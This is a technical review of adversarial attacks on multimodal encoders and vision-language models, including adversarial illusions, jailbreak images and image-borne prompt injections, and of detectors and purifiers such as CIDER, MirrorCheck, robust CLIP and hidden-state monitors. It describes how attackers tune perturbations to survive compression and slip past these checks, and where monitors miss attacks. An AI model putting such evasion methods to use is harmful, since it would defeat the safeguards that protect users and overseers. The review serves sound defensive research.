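The ImageBind encoder turns each input into one vector. Developers can build a classifier, a search tool and an image generator on it, and each receives only that vector. If someone alters a photograph so that its vector lies next to that of an unrelated text, all three systems treat the photograph as if it matched the text. Zhang and colleagues named such inputs adversarial illusions in 2023. To a person, an illusion looks or sounds like the original.

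The attacker doesn't need to know which systems will use the input. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an accessibility app that describes images aloud. The app doesn't accept text, but an attacker could still choose any text for it to describe.

The tests used ImageBind and AudioCLIP, an encoder that adds sound to CLIP. Images and their correct labels had an average cosine similarity of 0.29 in ImageBind and 0.14 in AudioCLIP. Altered images reached 0.96 and 0.78 with unrelated labels, although no colour value had changed by more than 16 on a scale of 0 to 255. Classifiers built on the two encoders gave the attacker's label to all of these images. When colour values could change by at most 1, the classifiers still gave the attacker's label to 93% of images with ImageBind and 90% with AudioCLIP. Because contrastive training leaves even matching pairs far apart, an altered image can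 be closer to a caption than any real picture of what the caption describes.

The same illusions misled other systems that use ImageBind vectors. BindDiffusion generates pictures from these vectors. A separate classifier recognised the right subject in 42% of the pictures it generated from unaltered images. In the pictures generated from illusions, the classifier recognised the attacker's subject in 64% and the original subject in none. PandaGPT, a language model that takes ImageBind vectors as input, described thermal images of street scenes. About two-thirds of its descriptions of altered images mentioned something unsafe, compared with none for the originals. Attacks through sound also succeeded against both encoders at least 99% of the time at moderate levels of alteration. Illusions prepared on one public encoder often worked on related ones, which helps attackers when developers reuse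 a public encoder.

These results apply most directly to systems that use the encoder's final vector. LLaVA doesn't, so an image that misleads a CLIP classifier won't necessarily mislead LLaVA in the same way. Still, the problem persists in newer models, and a 2026 survey by Jain and colleagues lists adversarial illusions among the key routes of attack.

### Comparing an input with its own copy

Suppose a marketplace checks sellers' photos against their listing titles, and someone has altered a photo of a cat to pass as a photo of a handbag. The similarities in this table are invented.

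| Comparison | Unaltered cat photo | Altered cat photo |
|---|---|---|
| Photo and "a cat on a sofa" | 0.29 | 0.09 |
| Photo and "a leather handbag" | 0.08 | 0.85 |
| Photo and its own cleaned copy | 0.92 | 0.25 |
| Cleaned copy and "a cat on a sofa" | 0.28 | 0.26 |

If the marketplace accepts any photo that scores above 0.20 with its title, the altered photo passes easily. It matches "a leather handbag" better than real photos of handbags do.

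In the third row, the marketplace instead cleans the photo, for example by compressing it, and compares the image vectors from before and after. Compression hardly affects the cat, so the unaltered photo scores 0.92. But compression destroys much of the alteration, so cleaning the altered photo moves its vector back toward the cat. The similarity between its uploaded and cleaned versions is 0.25, below the threshold of 0.70, so the altered photo fails.

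The marketplace could instead reject images whose similarity scores with a text are suspiciously high, but an attacker can aim for a lower score. In one version of the attack on ImageBind, altered images had an average similarity score of 0.26 with their target labels, slightly below the figure for correct labels, and 98% of them still fooled the classifier.

Zhang and colleagues tested the check that compares an image with altered copies of itself on 100 images, using six mild changes that included compression, blurring and flipping. In ImageBind, unaltered images had an average similarity of 0.88 with their copies, and illusions had 0.37. The team then made illusions designed to survive compression, which averaged 0.78, and their range overlapped with that of the unaltered images. These illusions matched the target label less closely, with a similarity of 0.36 against 0.77 for ordinary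 illusions in the same test, but 72% still fooled the classifier.

### CIDER and the user's question

Xu, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-modality Information Check for Detecting Jailbreaking in Multimodal Large Language Models*, applied the idea to jailbreaks. They found that an image with a jailbreak perturbation lies closer to a harmful request than a clean image does, as if it carried some of the request's content. The similarity alone was a poor test, because it varied too much from one request to another. The change in similarity after denoising worked better, and their detector, CIDER, flags an image when

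$$\langle E_{\text{text}}, E_{\text{image}} \rangle - \langle E_{\text{text}}, E_{\text{denoised}} \rangle > \tau$$

where the angle brackets stand for cosine similarity. CIDER runs 350 rounds of denoising and makes the comparison every 50 rounds. If any drop exceeds $\tau$, the system refuses to answer. Xu and colleagues set $\tau$ so that 95% of clean images pass.

CIDER detected about 80% of altered inputs, and 94% on a second attack of the same general type. It added roughly one second to each query. With CIDER in place, the attack success rate fell from 60% to 0% on LLaVA-1.5-7B and from 57% to 9% on MiniGPT-4. The 800 inputs in the main test cover few distinct images, since they combine 160 harmful requests with what works out to five altered images.

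CIDER's threshold was set to reject 5% of clean images, which should lower performance by about 5%, but scores on MM-Vet, a general test of vision-language skills, fell by about 30%. Xu and colleagues attribute the drop to refusing outright whenever CIDER flags an image. They also set the threshold using clean images paired with unrelated harmful requests, which may have contributed. Real users mostly ask about the picture they have uploaded, so the similarity between image and request starts higher and has further to fall when denoising removes detail.

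Even a true 5% false positive rate would be a problem if attacks are rare. If one image in a thousand is altered, CIDER would flag about 60 harmless images for every altered one it caught.

### MirrorCheck and the regenerated image

*MirrorCheck* (Fares, Ziu and colleagues, 2024) compares the image with a new picture instead of a cleaned copy. The protected VLM first describes the image. A text-to-image model then generates a picture from the description, and an image encoder compares that picture with the original. If an attacker has made the VLM describe a cat as a handbag, the generated picture shows a handbag and doesn't match the original.

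A more direct check, using CLIP to compare the image with the VLM's description, failed in their tests. It was right for only 51% to 62% of images, when half the images were altered and guessing would score 50%. This is the same check the marketplace tried first. The description comes from the misled model, and an alteration that misleads the VLM may well mislead CLIP in the same direction.

MirrorCheck scored between 89% and 99% on models that wrote captions or descriptions, and between 66% and 92% on models that answered questions, perhaps because an answer to a narrow question leaves out most of the image. In Fares and colleagues' own comparison, CIDER was more accurate than MirrorCheck on OpenFlamingo (84% against 81%) and on MiniGPT-4 (85% against 67%), although they say MirrorCheck consistently outperforms the alternatives. MirrorCheck is also slow, at about 15 seconds per image. Using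 fewer drawing steps cuts this to 1.2 seconds, which they say reduces detection by a small amount.

An attacker who knows about the check might try to fool the VLM and the image encoder together. To make this harder, a second version of MirrorCheck picks its drawing model and encoders at random for each image and adds a little noise to the encoders' weights. Against an attacker with full knowledge of the system, it detected more than 98% of altered images when it used at least seven encoders. The test used ten images, each with one target, so the result is encouraging but doesn't establish a reliable rate.

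### One direction for all attacks

CIDER and MirrorCheck both have to produce a second image. *NEARSIDE*, the method in *Effective and Efficient Adversarial Detection for Vision-Language Models via A Single Vector* (2024), instead uses one vector calculated in advance from pairs of clean and altered images. This vector is the "attacking direction", the direction in which the model's vectors move when an attack changes its behaviour from harmless to harmful. The detector flags a new input if the input's vector closely matches that direction. This takes very little computation beyond running the model.

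The paper calls these vectors embeddings, but they are hidden states in this report's terms, because they come from the last input token at the language model's last layer. NEARSIDE is therefore closer to the monitors that read a language model's layers than to an encoder check. By that layer the model has combined the image with the question, so the detector has more information than an encoder vector would provide. But the defender must run the language model to get the detector's result, and needs access to the model's internals.

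### Simple repairs and CrossFire

If a defence can only detect a manipulated image, the developer has to refuse the image. Repairing the input would let the system still answer the user's question, and would make false alarms less harmful.

JPEG compression is the repair that takes the least compute. Against the 2023 illusions, it reduced the attacker's success rate in classification from 100% to 5% on ImageBind and 27% on AudioCLIP. When Zhang and colleagues accounted for compression while preparing the illusions, the success rate on compressed images rose to 88% on ImageBind and 94% on AudioCLIP.

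Compression did much worse against CrossFire, a later attack on shared embeddings, even though the attack was not designed to withstand it. In *Adversarial Attacks to Multi-Modal Models*, Dou, Hu and colleagues (2024) tried five treatments on altered images and one on altered sounds. They counted an attack as successful if the generated picture showed a tiger, the attacker's chosen subject, or the generated text mentioned one.

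| Treatment | Success in generated pictures | Success in generated text |
|---|---|---|
| Image, none | 98% | 87% |
| Image, doubled in size | 97% | 87% |
| Image, halved in size | 97% | 85% |
| Image, rotated at random | 97% | 86% |
| Image, JPEG compression | 91% | 79% |
| Image, diffusion denoising | 87% | 75% |
| Sound, none | 94% | 86% |
| Sound, diffusion denoising | 89% | 81% |

The scoring may explain part of the contrast with the earlier JPEG result. Dou and colleagues had a classifier choose among ten animals, so a picture only had to look more like a tiger than like the other nine. But the text results show the same pattern, and they don't depend on that list. A defender can't assume that a treatment that works on one set of altered images will work on another.

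Repair has also done badly against jailbreak images. Xu and colleagues tested a version of CIDER that passes the denoised image to the model instead of refusing. This hardly affected ordinary performance, but it lost much of the protection because many denoised images still produced jailbreaks. Denoising in CIDER is therefore more reliable for detecting altered images than for repairing them.

### Purification with ten copies and a vote

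Akbarian, Baninajjar and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Illusion*, developed a stronger repair for illusions. Their best version uses a variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds the image from it. The rebuilt image keeps the features that natural images share and tends to lose the fine patterns that an alteration relies on. The defence works in four steps:

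1. The VAE compresses the incoming image into a code.
2. It adds random noise to the code and rebuilds the image, and repeats this to produce ten slightly different copies.
3. ImageBind encodes each copy, and the system built on it produces a label for each.
4. The defence returns the most common label.

Akbarian and colleagues tested this on the altered images that Zhang and colleagues released. BindDiffusion generated a picture from each embedding, and a classifier labelled the picture. The table gives the share of labels that matched the original subject or the attacker's target.

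| Treatment | Unaltered image, right label | Altered image, right label | Altered image, attacker's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 0% | 62% |
| JPEG compression | 37% | 25% | 0% |
| Random shift, turn or stretch | 36% | 32% | 0% |
| VAE, one copy | 43% | 22% | 0% |
| Diffusion model, ten copies and a vote | 45% | 34% | 0% |
| VAE, ten copies and a vote | 46% | 43% | 0% |

With the full method, the classifier's top five labels included the right one for 68% of altered images, about the same as the 66% for unaltered images without the defence. The average similarity between an altered image's embedding and that of its original rose from 0.11 to 0.82 after treatment, while its similarity to the attacker's text fell from 0.72 to 0.12. The paper's introduction describes the 0.82 as similarity to the correct text, but it must be similarity to the original image, because unaltered images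 score exactly 1 on the same measure.

Every treatment in the table, including JPEG compression, stopped the attacker from getting the chosen label. The full method is better at recovering what the image showed, mostly because of the vote. A single VAE copy recovered only 22% of the right labels, fewer than JPEG compression did. The vote also accounts for most of the small gain on unaltered images, since a single copy scored 43%, compared with 42% without treatment. The simpler treatments seem to have had only one attempt each, so the comparison doesn't show whether voting over ten randomly shifted copies would work as well as voting over ten VAE copies.

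A vote also requires answers that can match exactly, such as labels. In a test with written descriptions, making more copies did not significantly improve the results. A chatbot could still use a purified image, but it would lose the vote, which was the part of the method that helped most.

Akbarian and colleagues report that the VAE takes 0.3 seconds to run, less than 2% of the 18 seconds for their whole pipeline. That figure covers only the purifier. Voting requires a label for each of the ten copies, so most of the pipeline has to run ten times, in parallel on more hardware or one after another.

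Akbarian and colleagues also gave the attacker access to the VAE. After 3,000 optimisation steps, most attacks still had a similarity below 0.19 with the target text, whereas undefended attacks usually passed 0.8 within 1,000 steps. The VAE may block the attack, or this particular attack may search badly through a VAE, since Akbarian and colleagues attribute the result partly to disrupted gradients, which an attacker uses to work out how to change each pixel. Fares and colleagues designed their adaptive test of MirrorCheck to work around that problem. A similar test of the VAE, with more steps, would be better evidence.

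### Training the encoder to resist

Another approach leaves the image alone and changes the encoder. *Robust CLIP* (2024) fine-tunes CLIP's image encoder so that an altered image receives nearly the same embedding as the original did before fine-tuning. If $\phi_{\text{org}}$ is the original encoder and $\phi$ the new one, the training solves

$$\min_{\phi} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \big\| \phi(x_i + \delta) - \phi_{\text{org}}(x_i) \big\|_2^2$$

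The inner part searches for the small change $\delta$ that moves the embedding of image $x_i$ furthest from where it should be. The outer part adjusts the encoder to reduce that movement. The method, FARE, needs no labels or captions.

Because the training target is the old encoder's output, unaltered images would keep exactly the same embeddings if the loss reached zero, and a developer could put the new encoder into an existing VLM without retraining anything else. In practice the loss doesn't reach zero, so swapping the encoders lowers accuracy somewhat on unaltered images, and the developer has to measure by how much.

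An earlier method, TeCoA, trained the encoder to classify altered images correctly, using the text embeddings of class names as a guide. According to *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025), this led to overfitting, which FARE reduced by dropping the text encoder. The paper's own method, QT-AFT, guides training with higher-quality text than class names. All three methods act before deployment and add no checks when the model runs, unlike CIDER's denoising or MirrorCheck's drawings.

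These defences all have to set a limit $\epsilon$ on the changes the encoder should ignore. Zhang and colleagues argue that no limit is right for every image. They found a change larger than 0.3, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, that left an image looking much the same, and a smaller change that made it look like something else. A low limit therefore leaves the encoder open to large changes that people would barely notice, while a high limit would make it confuse pictures that people can tell apart. This is a good argument against expecting complete protection. It is weaker for the illusions in their own tests, which changed images by at most about 0.13, because an encoder that resisted every change up to that size would stop them.

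### Checking the prompt of an image generator

A text-to-image model usually starts with a text encoder, whose output guides image generation. A developer can inspect that output before the model generates an image. *Latent Guard* (2024) adds a small trained component on top of the text encoder that maps prompts and a list of forbidden concepts into a new space. The system blocks any prompt that lies close enough to a forbidden concept in that space.

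An ordinary blacklist looks for particular words, so a user can get round it with a synonym or a description. Latent Guard compares the meaning of a prompt with the meanings of listed concepts. It was trained contrastively, on examples written by a language model, to detect the same concept in different wordings. The paper reports that it also works on some prompts that attackers have deliberately disguised. The operator can add or remove concepts without retraining, which is harder with a classifier trained on fixed categories of harm.

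Latent Guard checks for a harmful subject, whereas the image defences check for signs of tampering. But it works only if the user supplies a text prompt. BindDiffusion can generate a picture from an image embedding instead, and a check on the text encoder would then have no input. The developer would need a similar check on the image embedding, which an attacker could try to mislead with an adversarial illusion.

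### When the photograph is genuine

These defences can all work as intended and still let harmful instructions reach the language model if the image hasn't been manipulated. Suppose a user photographs a printed page of instructions for making a weapon and asks a VLM to explain step three. Denoising the unaltered photograph barely changes its embedding, so CIDER has no drop in similarity to detect. The VLM describes the page accurately, so the image MirrorCheck generates from that description should resemble the photograph. A VAE that works well returns a readable page, and a robust encoder gives the page the same embedding as the original encoder did.

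Xu and colleagues designed CIDER for optimised perturbations and acknowledge that its effect on other jailbreaks is uncertain. In their utility test, CIDER had little effect on the models' ability to read text in images. This is good for someone who uploads a receipt, but it also suggests that pages of text mostly pass the check. For harmful requests written as text in images, Xu and colleagues suggest optical character recognition, which extracts the words so that a text filter can examine them. This method doesn't use the embedding, and it can't catch a split request whose picture contains no words.

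## Can a defence read harmful intent in the hidden states?

Encoder defences can let through a genuine photograph of weapon-making instructions because nobody has tampered with it. But if the user asks the VLM to explain step three, the hidden state at the last input position can contain information from both the photograph and the question. A monitor that reads hidden states at this stage could catch the request before the model writes anything.

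Several teams have built such monitors. Each had to decide which layers to read and how to turn thousands of numbers into one score.

### OmniGuard and the U-Score

In some layers of a VLM, an image and its caption have similar hidden states, although they entered the model as very different vectors. Verma, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *OMNIGUARD*, look for the layer where matching inputs are most similar compared with mismatched ones, and train a classifier on its hidden states. They expect such a layer to represent harmful content similarly whether it arrives as text, image or sound.

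To find the layer, they take $N$ images with captions and average the hidden states over all the tokens of each. They then compute the U-Score:

$$U = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} \cos(e_i, l_i) - \frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i \neq j} \cos(e_i, l_j)$$

$e_i$ is the vector of caption $i$, and $l_i$ is the vector of its image. The first term is the average cosine similarity of matched pairs, and the second is the average for mismatched pairs. Suppose a photo of a dog has a similarity of 0.8 with its caption, and a photo of soup has 0.7 with its caption. If the mismatched pairs score 0.3 and 0.2, the averages are 0.75 and 0.25, and the U-Score is 0.5. The second term is subtracted because in some layers all vectors point roughly the same way, so even mismatched pairs score high. If every pair in a layer scored 0.9, the U-Score would be zero.

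For images, the team used 517 examples from MM-Vet v2, a general skills test, with captions written by the open model Molmo-7B. The U-Score peaked at layer 22 of Molmo's 28. For sound, they used 636 recordings with transcripts, and the score peaked at layer 21 of 32 in the speech model LLaMA-Omni 8B. They trained a small neural network on the vectors from each of these layers to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. Its average accuracy was 88.31% on images and 93.09% on audio. Because it reuses hidden states the model already computes, it was about 120 times faster than the fastest separate guard model in their test.

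A layer with a high U-Score represents content similarly across modalities, but another layer might separate harmful from harmless requests better. Verma and colleagues checked this only for text, in Llama 3.3 70B. Their chosen layer, 57, gave an accuracy of 73.4%, compared with 64.4% at layer 10, 68.3% at layer 75 and 59.1% at the last layer. They trained the image classifier on image examples, so their results don't show whether a classifier trained on text would recognise harm in a picture. One reason to doubt that it would is that Zou and colleagues' text-trained probes missed about 70% of unsafe image requests in their test.

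### Harm, or the dataset it came from?

The image classifier's harmful training examples came from VLSafe and JailBreakV-28K, a large collection of jailbreaks with images. Its harmless examples all came from MM-Vet v2. A classifier could separate these collections by the phrasing of their questions or the style of their pictures, without learning anything about harm.

The published image tests can't rule this out, because all eleven test sets consist of harmful requests. The 88.31% is therefore a detection rate, and a classifier that flagged every input would have scored 100%. Verma and colleagues don't report how many ordinary pictures their classifier would flag.

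Five of the test sets contain images of harmful requests written in disguised forms. The classifier detected only 0.4% of the requests in base64, an encoding that turns text into a string of letters, digits and symbols, but at least 98.8% in each of the other four sets, which include rotated and mirrored text. If it reacted to any picture of lettering, it should have flagged the base64 requests too. The failure suggests that the classifier depends on the model understanding the text, which the team names as a limit of the method.

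The audio experiment has a better design. The harmful and harmless training examples came from the same text collection, and the same speech program read them all aloud, so the classifier couldn't tell them apart by source. One of the nine audio test sets, taken from a collection of online comments, also seems to be about half harmless, because a text guard model that flagged almost nothing in the other sets was 49% accurate on the written version of this one. OmniGuard was 82% accurate on the spoken version, its lowest accuracy on any audio set.

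A test with only one source of harmless inputs can make a very simple detector look excellent. In *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring*, Hua, Li and colleagues (2025) gave a detector 414 harmless inputs from MM-Vet v2 and no attacks, and had it flag anything far from them. They tested it on the rest of MM-Vet v2 and three collections of attacks. It reached an AUROC of 0.994, where AUROC is the chance that a random harmful input scores higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The detector can't have learned what attacks have in common, since it was given none. Learning what MM-Vet inputs look like was enough, because all the harmless inputs in the test came from the same dataset.

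### Novelty mistaken for malice

Outside such a test, a detector of this kind treats anything unfamiliar as an attack. Hua and colleagues showed this with JailDAM, an earlier detector that learns only from harmless inputs. In its original test, it caught 98% of attacks, and 95% of its alarms were correct. When they added harmless inputs of kinds it had not trained on, including medical scans with questions about them, it still caught 95% of attacks, but only 57% of its alarms were correct.

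Their alternative, representational contrastive scoring, measures how far an input is from known harmless examples and from known harmful ones. It first chooses a layer using pairs of text prompts that are almost identical except that one is harmful. The prompts in each pair share a topic and style, so a layer that separates them probably represents something closer to harm. The best layers were 14 to 16 of 32 in LLaVA-1.6-7B, and 20 to 22 of 28 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

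A small network then compresses the last token's hidden state from thousands of numbers to 256. Its training pulls inputs from the same dataset together and pushes the centres of the harmful and harmless groups apart. In the simpler version, K-nearest contrastive detection (KCD), the score of a compressed vector $z$ is

$$s(z) = \|z - z^{\text{harmless}}_{(50)}\| - \|z - z^{\text{harmful}}_{(50)}\|$$

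where the subscript marks the 50th-nearest example of each kind. Using the 50th neighbour rather than the first stops a few odd examples from deciding the result. A second version, Mahalanobis contrastive detection (MCD), treats each dataset as a cloud with its own centre and spread, and compares the distances to the nearest harmless and harmful clouds.

The numbers in this table are invented.

| Input | Distance to harmless examples | Distance to harmful examples | Score |
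|---|---|---|---|
| Question about a holiday photo | 0.3 | 1.2 | −0.9 |
| Question about an X-ray | 1.1 | 1.3 | −0.2 |
| Jailbreak | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

A detector that used only the first column of distances would score the X-ray as more suspicious than the jailbreak. With a threshold of 0, the contrastive score flags the jailbreak but not the X-ray. In the experiments, Hua and colleagues set the threshold using held-out training data, to balance missed attacks against false alarms.

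KCD and MCD were trained on 1,000 harmless and 1,000 harmful inputs, then tested on data from other sources or with a different type of attack, including optimised image perturbations and FigStep, which writes the request into the image. On LLaVA, KCD caught 94.1% of attacks and flagged 10.1% of harmless inputs, while MCD caught 97.2% and flagged 15.2%. On Qwen2.5-VL, the two versions caught between 95% and 98% of attacks but flagged 18% to 25% of harmless inputs. These false positive rates would be far too high for a public chatbot. The method mistakes unfamiliar inputs for harmful ones less often, but it still does so.

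Some of the improvement comes from contrasting harmful examples with harmless ones. When Hua and colleagues gave JailDAM harmful examples as well, its AUROC rose from 0.79 to 0.92, although it still used CLIP embeddings. MCD reached 0.99 with LLaVA's hidden states. This comparison supports the claim that access to the model's internals helps, but not their stronger conclusion that it is essential.

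The method also misses some attacks that are absent from its training data. In a multi-turn attack, the user starts with innocent questions and becomes more explicit over several messages. Neither version detected these attacks without training examples, but five to ten examples brought detection close to perfect. An unseen attack is therefore detectable if its hidden state lies near those of known attacks, and the hidden states of multi-turn attacks were evidently too close to those of harmless conversations.

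### HiddenDetect and the vocabulary of refusal

A detector can avoid training on attacks by using the model's own vocabulary. The calculation that turns a VLM's final hidden state into scores for the next token also works on hidden states from earlier layers, where it shows roughly which words score highly. If "sorry" and "illegal" score highly at a middle layer, the request probably resembles those the model learned to refuse.

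Jiang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *HiddenDetect*, collected a model's refusals of harmful image-and-text prompts and listed the most frequent refusal words. They then looked at the five highest-scoring tokens at each layer, added any related words they had missed, and repeated this until few new ones appeared. The published list has 20 tokens, including "sorry", "unfortunately", "warning", "criminal" and "deadly". The refusal vector $r$ has a 1 for each of these tokens and a 0 for every other token. If $h_l$ is the hidden state at the last position in layer $l$, and $W$ is the matrix that converts hidden states into token scores, the layer's refusal signal is

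$$F_l = \cos(W h_l, r)$$

To choose the layers, Jiang and colleagues ran six harmful and six harmless prompts and measured how much higher $F_l$ was for the harmful ones. They kept the range of layers where this difference was larger than at the last layer, which was layers 16 to 29 in LLaVA-1.6-7B. The monitor's score is the area under the curve of $F_l$ across that range. If three neighbouring layers had values of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2, the area would be 0.20 + 0.25 = 0.45. The monitor flags an input when its score exceeds a threshold that the operator sets. They report AUROC, which doesn't depend on any one threshold.

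| Model | XSTest (text) | FigStep requests as text | MM-SafetyBench (images) | FigStep (images) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 0.868 | 0.976 | 0.997 | 0.846 |
| CogVLM | 0.834 | 0.962 | 0.991 | 0.823 |
| Qwen-VL | 0.762 | 0.866 | 0.910 | 0.764 |

XSTest is the hardest of the text tests because its harmless prompts sound dangerous. The harmless inputs in both image tests came from MM-Vet, so the image scores share the weakness that the 414-example detector exposed. Of the six harmful prompts used to choose layers, two follow the wording of MM-SafetyBench and another follows FigStep, which may have favoured layers that suit those tests.

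The word list mixes apologies with words for danger, so a high score could mean that the model is about to refuse, or that it represents the topic as dangerous whether or not it will refuse. The second signal would be more useful in a monitor, because a request the model refuses anyway needs no alarm. AUROC over all harmful inputs doesn't distinguish the two signals.

Jiang and colleagues also plotted the refusal signal layer by layer for direct requests and indirect jailbreaks, with and without images. The signal was strong for direct requests, even when they came with a generated picture. It was weaker for indirect jailbreaks and peaked in later layers, and later still when a jailbreak included a generated picture. Attacks with a later peak succeeded more often. The team attributes this to the model first having to combine picture and text into a plain request, which leaves fewer layers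 in which to refuse it. The strong signal for direct requests with pictures fits this account, since it suggests that the delay comes from working out the request and not simply from the presence of an image. But the evidence is a correlation between a few curves and doesn't establish that the delay causes the jailbreaks to succeed.

### JailNeurons and the choice of harmless data

All three detectors read one layer or one continuous range of layers. In *From “Sure” to “Sorry”* (2026), Gan, Li and colleagues tested whether any single layer is enough. They trained a linear classifier at each layer of four VLMs, using one type of attack and one set of harmless inputs. At nearly every layer, the classifier separated the two with close to 100% accuracy. On other attacks and harmless data, every classifier for the open model Janus-Pro-7B fell below 80% accuracy on at least one dataset, and the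 classifiers for the other three models also generalised poorly.

Their own detector reads a few numbers from many layers. To find these numbers, the team takes jailbreaks that succeed and searches for the smallest part of a layer's output that they can switch off to make the model answer "sorry" instead. A mask $m$ holds a value between 0 and 1 for each number in the hidden state, and the layer's output $o$ becomes $(1-m) \odot o$, so a value of 1 switches a number off completely. The search minimises

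$$\lambda \|m\|_1 + \mathcal{L}_{CE}\big(f(m, x), \text{“sorry”}\big)$$

The first term penalises switching off more than necessary, and the second is small when the model is likely to answer "sorry". The numbers with high mask values are the JailNeurons. With the team's settings, they make up less than 2% of each layer, or about 80 of the 4,096 numbers in a hidden state of LLaVA-1.5-7B. The detector takes the JailNeurons from every fifth layer of LLaVA, starting with the first, and passes them to a linear classifier.

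Switching off the JailNeurons in one layer of LLaVA raised the probability of "Sorry" from almost zero to between 25% and 46%, depending on the layer. Switching off five times as many randomly chosen numbers left it at 0.5% or less. This confirms that a small set of numbers can restore a refusal. But because the search optimised the masks for this effect, the result doesn't show that the same numbers can be used to detect every jailbreak.

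Gan and colleagues tested their detector only on attacks that had succeeded against the target model, so the results exclude requests the model already refused. They trained the detector on JailBreakV and MM-Vet, and allowed at most 5% false positives. JAMLLM attacks, which use optimised image perturbations, were absent from training. The detector caught 94.2% of them in LLaVA and 85.3% in Janus-Pro. A detector trained only on FigStep caught 52.4% of JAMLLM attacks in LLaVA, so detection depends heavily on the variety of attacks used in training.

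Using only the JailNeurons mainly helped by reducing false alarms. A classifier that used all the activations from the same layers caught 87.4% of JAMLLM attacks but flagged 44.2% of ordinary text prompts. With the JailNeurons alone, it flagged 1.9% of those prompts.

The team also measured what happens when the harmless training data is narrow, which the OmniGuard image tests did not show. They kept the training attacks fixed and varied the harmless set. The table gives false positive rates in LLaVA.

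| Harmless training data | MM-Vet | MM-Bench | Text prompts | ScreenSpot | AndroidControl |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MM-Vet | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.9% | 2.2% | 1.2% |
| MM-Bench | 16.8% | 0.0% | 34.6% | 34.3% | 21.2% |
| Text prompts | 28.5% | 21.0% | 0.0% | 19.8% | 27.2% |

MM-Bench consists of multiple-choice questions about images, and the last two columns contain requests to agents that operate screens. A detector trained on multiple-choice questions seems to classify inputs as safe because they have that format, and one trained on text prompts seems to do so because they have no image. Both looked perfect on the kind of data they were trained on. The detector trained on MM-Vet, which has open-ended questions about varied images, transferred well. This is mildly reassuring about OmniGuard, which used the newer version of MM-Vet for its harmless examples, though it used a different classifier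 and layer.

The detector still has difficulty with requests that merely mention violence. It sometimes flagged "Please list key events from World War II", and it had a higher false positive rate on XSTest and on another collection of harmless requests that sound dangerous. Gan and colleagues call these stress tests rather than everyday use, but a history teacher or a nurse may well make such requests routinely.

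### SALLIE and the trouble with thresholds

*SALLIE* (Azov, Rivlin and Shtar, 2026) simplifies contrastive scoring and adds prompt injections, which are pieces of text in a web page, document or picture meant to override an application's instructions. It groups them with jailbreaks as one class of malicious inputs.

SALLIE takes the last token's hidden state at every layer in a chosen range and finds its nearest neighbours among stored examples. It scores each layer by the share of those neighbours that are malicious, then averages the scores across the range. If four of five neighbours are malicious at one layer, three at the next and all five at the third, the average is 0.8, and a threshold of 0.65 would flag the input. SALLIE has no trained projection, only an optional compression step that does not use the labels. It stores about 45,000 harmless and 20,000 malicious examples.

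The team chose thresholds that allowed at most 0.1% false positives on separate validation data. They compared three ways of setting up the detector. Shared calibration uses the same layers, number of neighbours, compression and threshold for every model. Threshold-only calibration adjusts only the threshold for each model. Full calibration chooses all four for each model. The table shows the results of full and threshold-only calibration on 646 visual attacks and 460 harmless visual inputs from other datasets.

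| Model | Full calibration: attacks caught / harmless flagged | Threshold only: attacks caught / harmless flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-vision | 100% / 10.7% | 97.5% / 0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 70.7% / 0% | 54.5% / 0% |
| SmolVLM2-2.2B | 28.2% / 0% | 22.8% / 0.2% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | not tested | 96.4% / 0.7% |

On Phi-3.5, the false positive rate was about 100 times the limit the team had set on validation data. Full calibration had produced a threshold of 0.06, which flags a picture if about one in sixteen of its neighbours is malicious. This threshold worked on the harmless validation images, but it flagged 37% of those in LLaVA-Bench, one of the test sets. The result on Gemma-4 is more encouraging, because the team had not used that model to choose the shared settings.

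Average detection rates can also hide complete failures. On Gemma-3, the fully calibrated detector caught 99% of the prompt injections in one collection but none of the 140 in another, which the team had converted from text to images. On Phi-3.5, it caught every attack in both collections. Developers therefore have to test each combination of model and attack, because the same detector design can catch every instance of an attack in one model and miss them all in another.

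### When another team runs the test

The detectors performed worse in other teams' experiments. HiddenDetect scored an AUROC of 0.846 on FigStep images in its own paper, but 0.577 when Hua and colleagues tested it on the same family of models. It caught 55% of FigStep attacks in a test by Gan and colleagues that allowed at most 5% false positives. It missed all 200 FigStep attacks when Azov and colleagues set its threshold by their strict rule.

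Azov and colleagues also rebuilt KCD, the version of contrastive scoring that uses neighbours. Hua and colleagues had suggested that operators could set its threshold to keep false positives under 1%. With the threshold set for a 0.1% false positive rate on validation data, KCD on Phi-3.5 flagged 9% of harmless visual inputs and 32% of harmless text in the test. Its results also varied with the random starting point used to train the projection, as Hua and colleagues had noticed. On Gemma-3, a score combining detection and precision on text was 0.94 and 0.95 in two runs and 0.32 in a third. These retests come from teams with a competing method, who may have tuned their own more carefully, but SALLIE's threshold drifted as well.

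| Method | Examples needed | Layers read | Attacks absent from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| OmniGuard | About 3,500 | 22 of 28 in Molmo | High detection on most sets, 0.4% on base64 images |
| HiddenDetect | 12 to choose layers, plus prompts that the model refuses | 16–29 of 32 in LLaVA-1.6 | Does not train on attacks; results vary widely between studies |
| Contrastive scoring | About 2,000 | 14–16 of 32 in LLaVA-1.6 | 94–97% caught in LLaVA with 10–15% false positives; failed on multi-turn attacks |
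| JailNeurons | A few hundred | Every fifth layer in LLaVA-1.5 | 94% of JAMLLM attacks in LLaVA, 85% in Janus-Pro |
| SALLIE | About 65,000 | A range chosen for each model | 28% to 100% of visual attacks, depending on the model |

None of the five needs an extra forward pass (another run of the input through the VLM) if it monitors the model that is answering. The only extra work is computing the score, which added 4% to 6% to the time of one forward pass for contrastive scoring. SALLIE's search through its stored examples can take longer than the pass itself. For pictures on Phi-3.5, the search took 1.7 seconds and the language model took 0.3 seconds, although compressing the stored vectors can cut the search time sharply.

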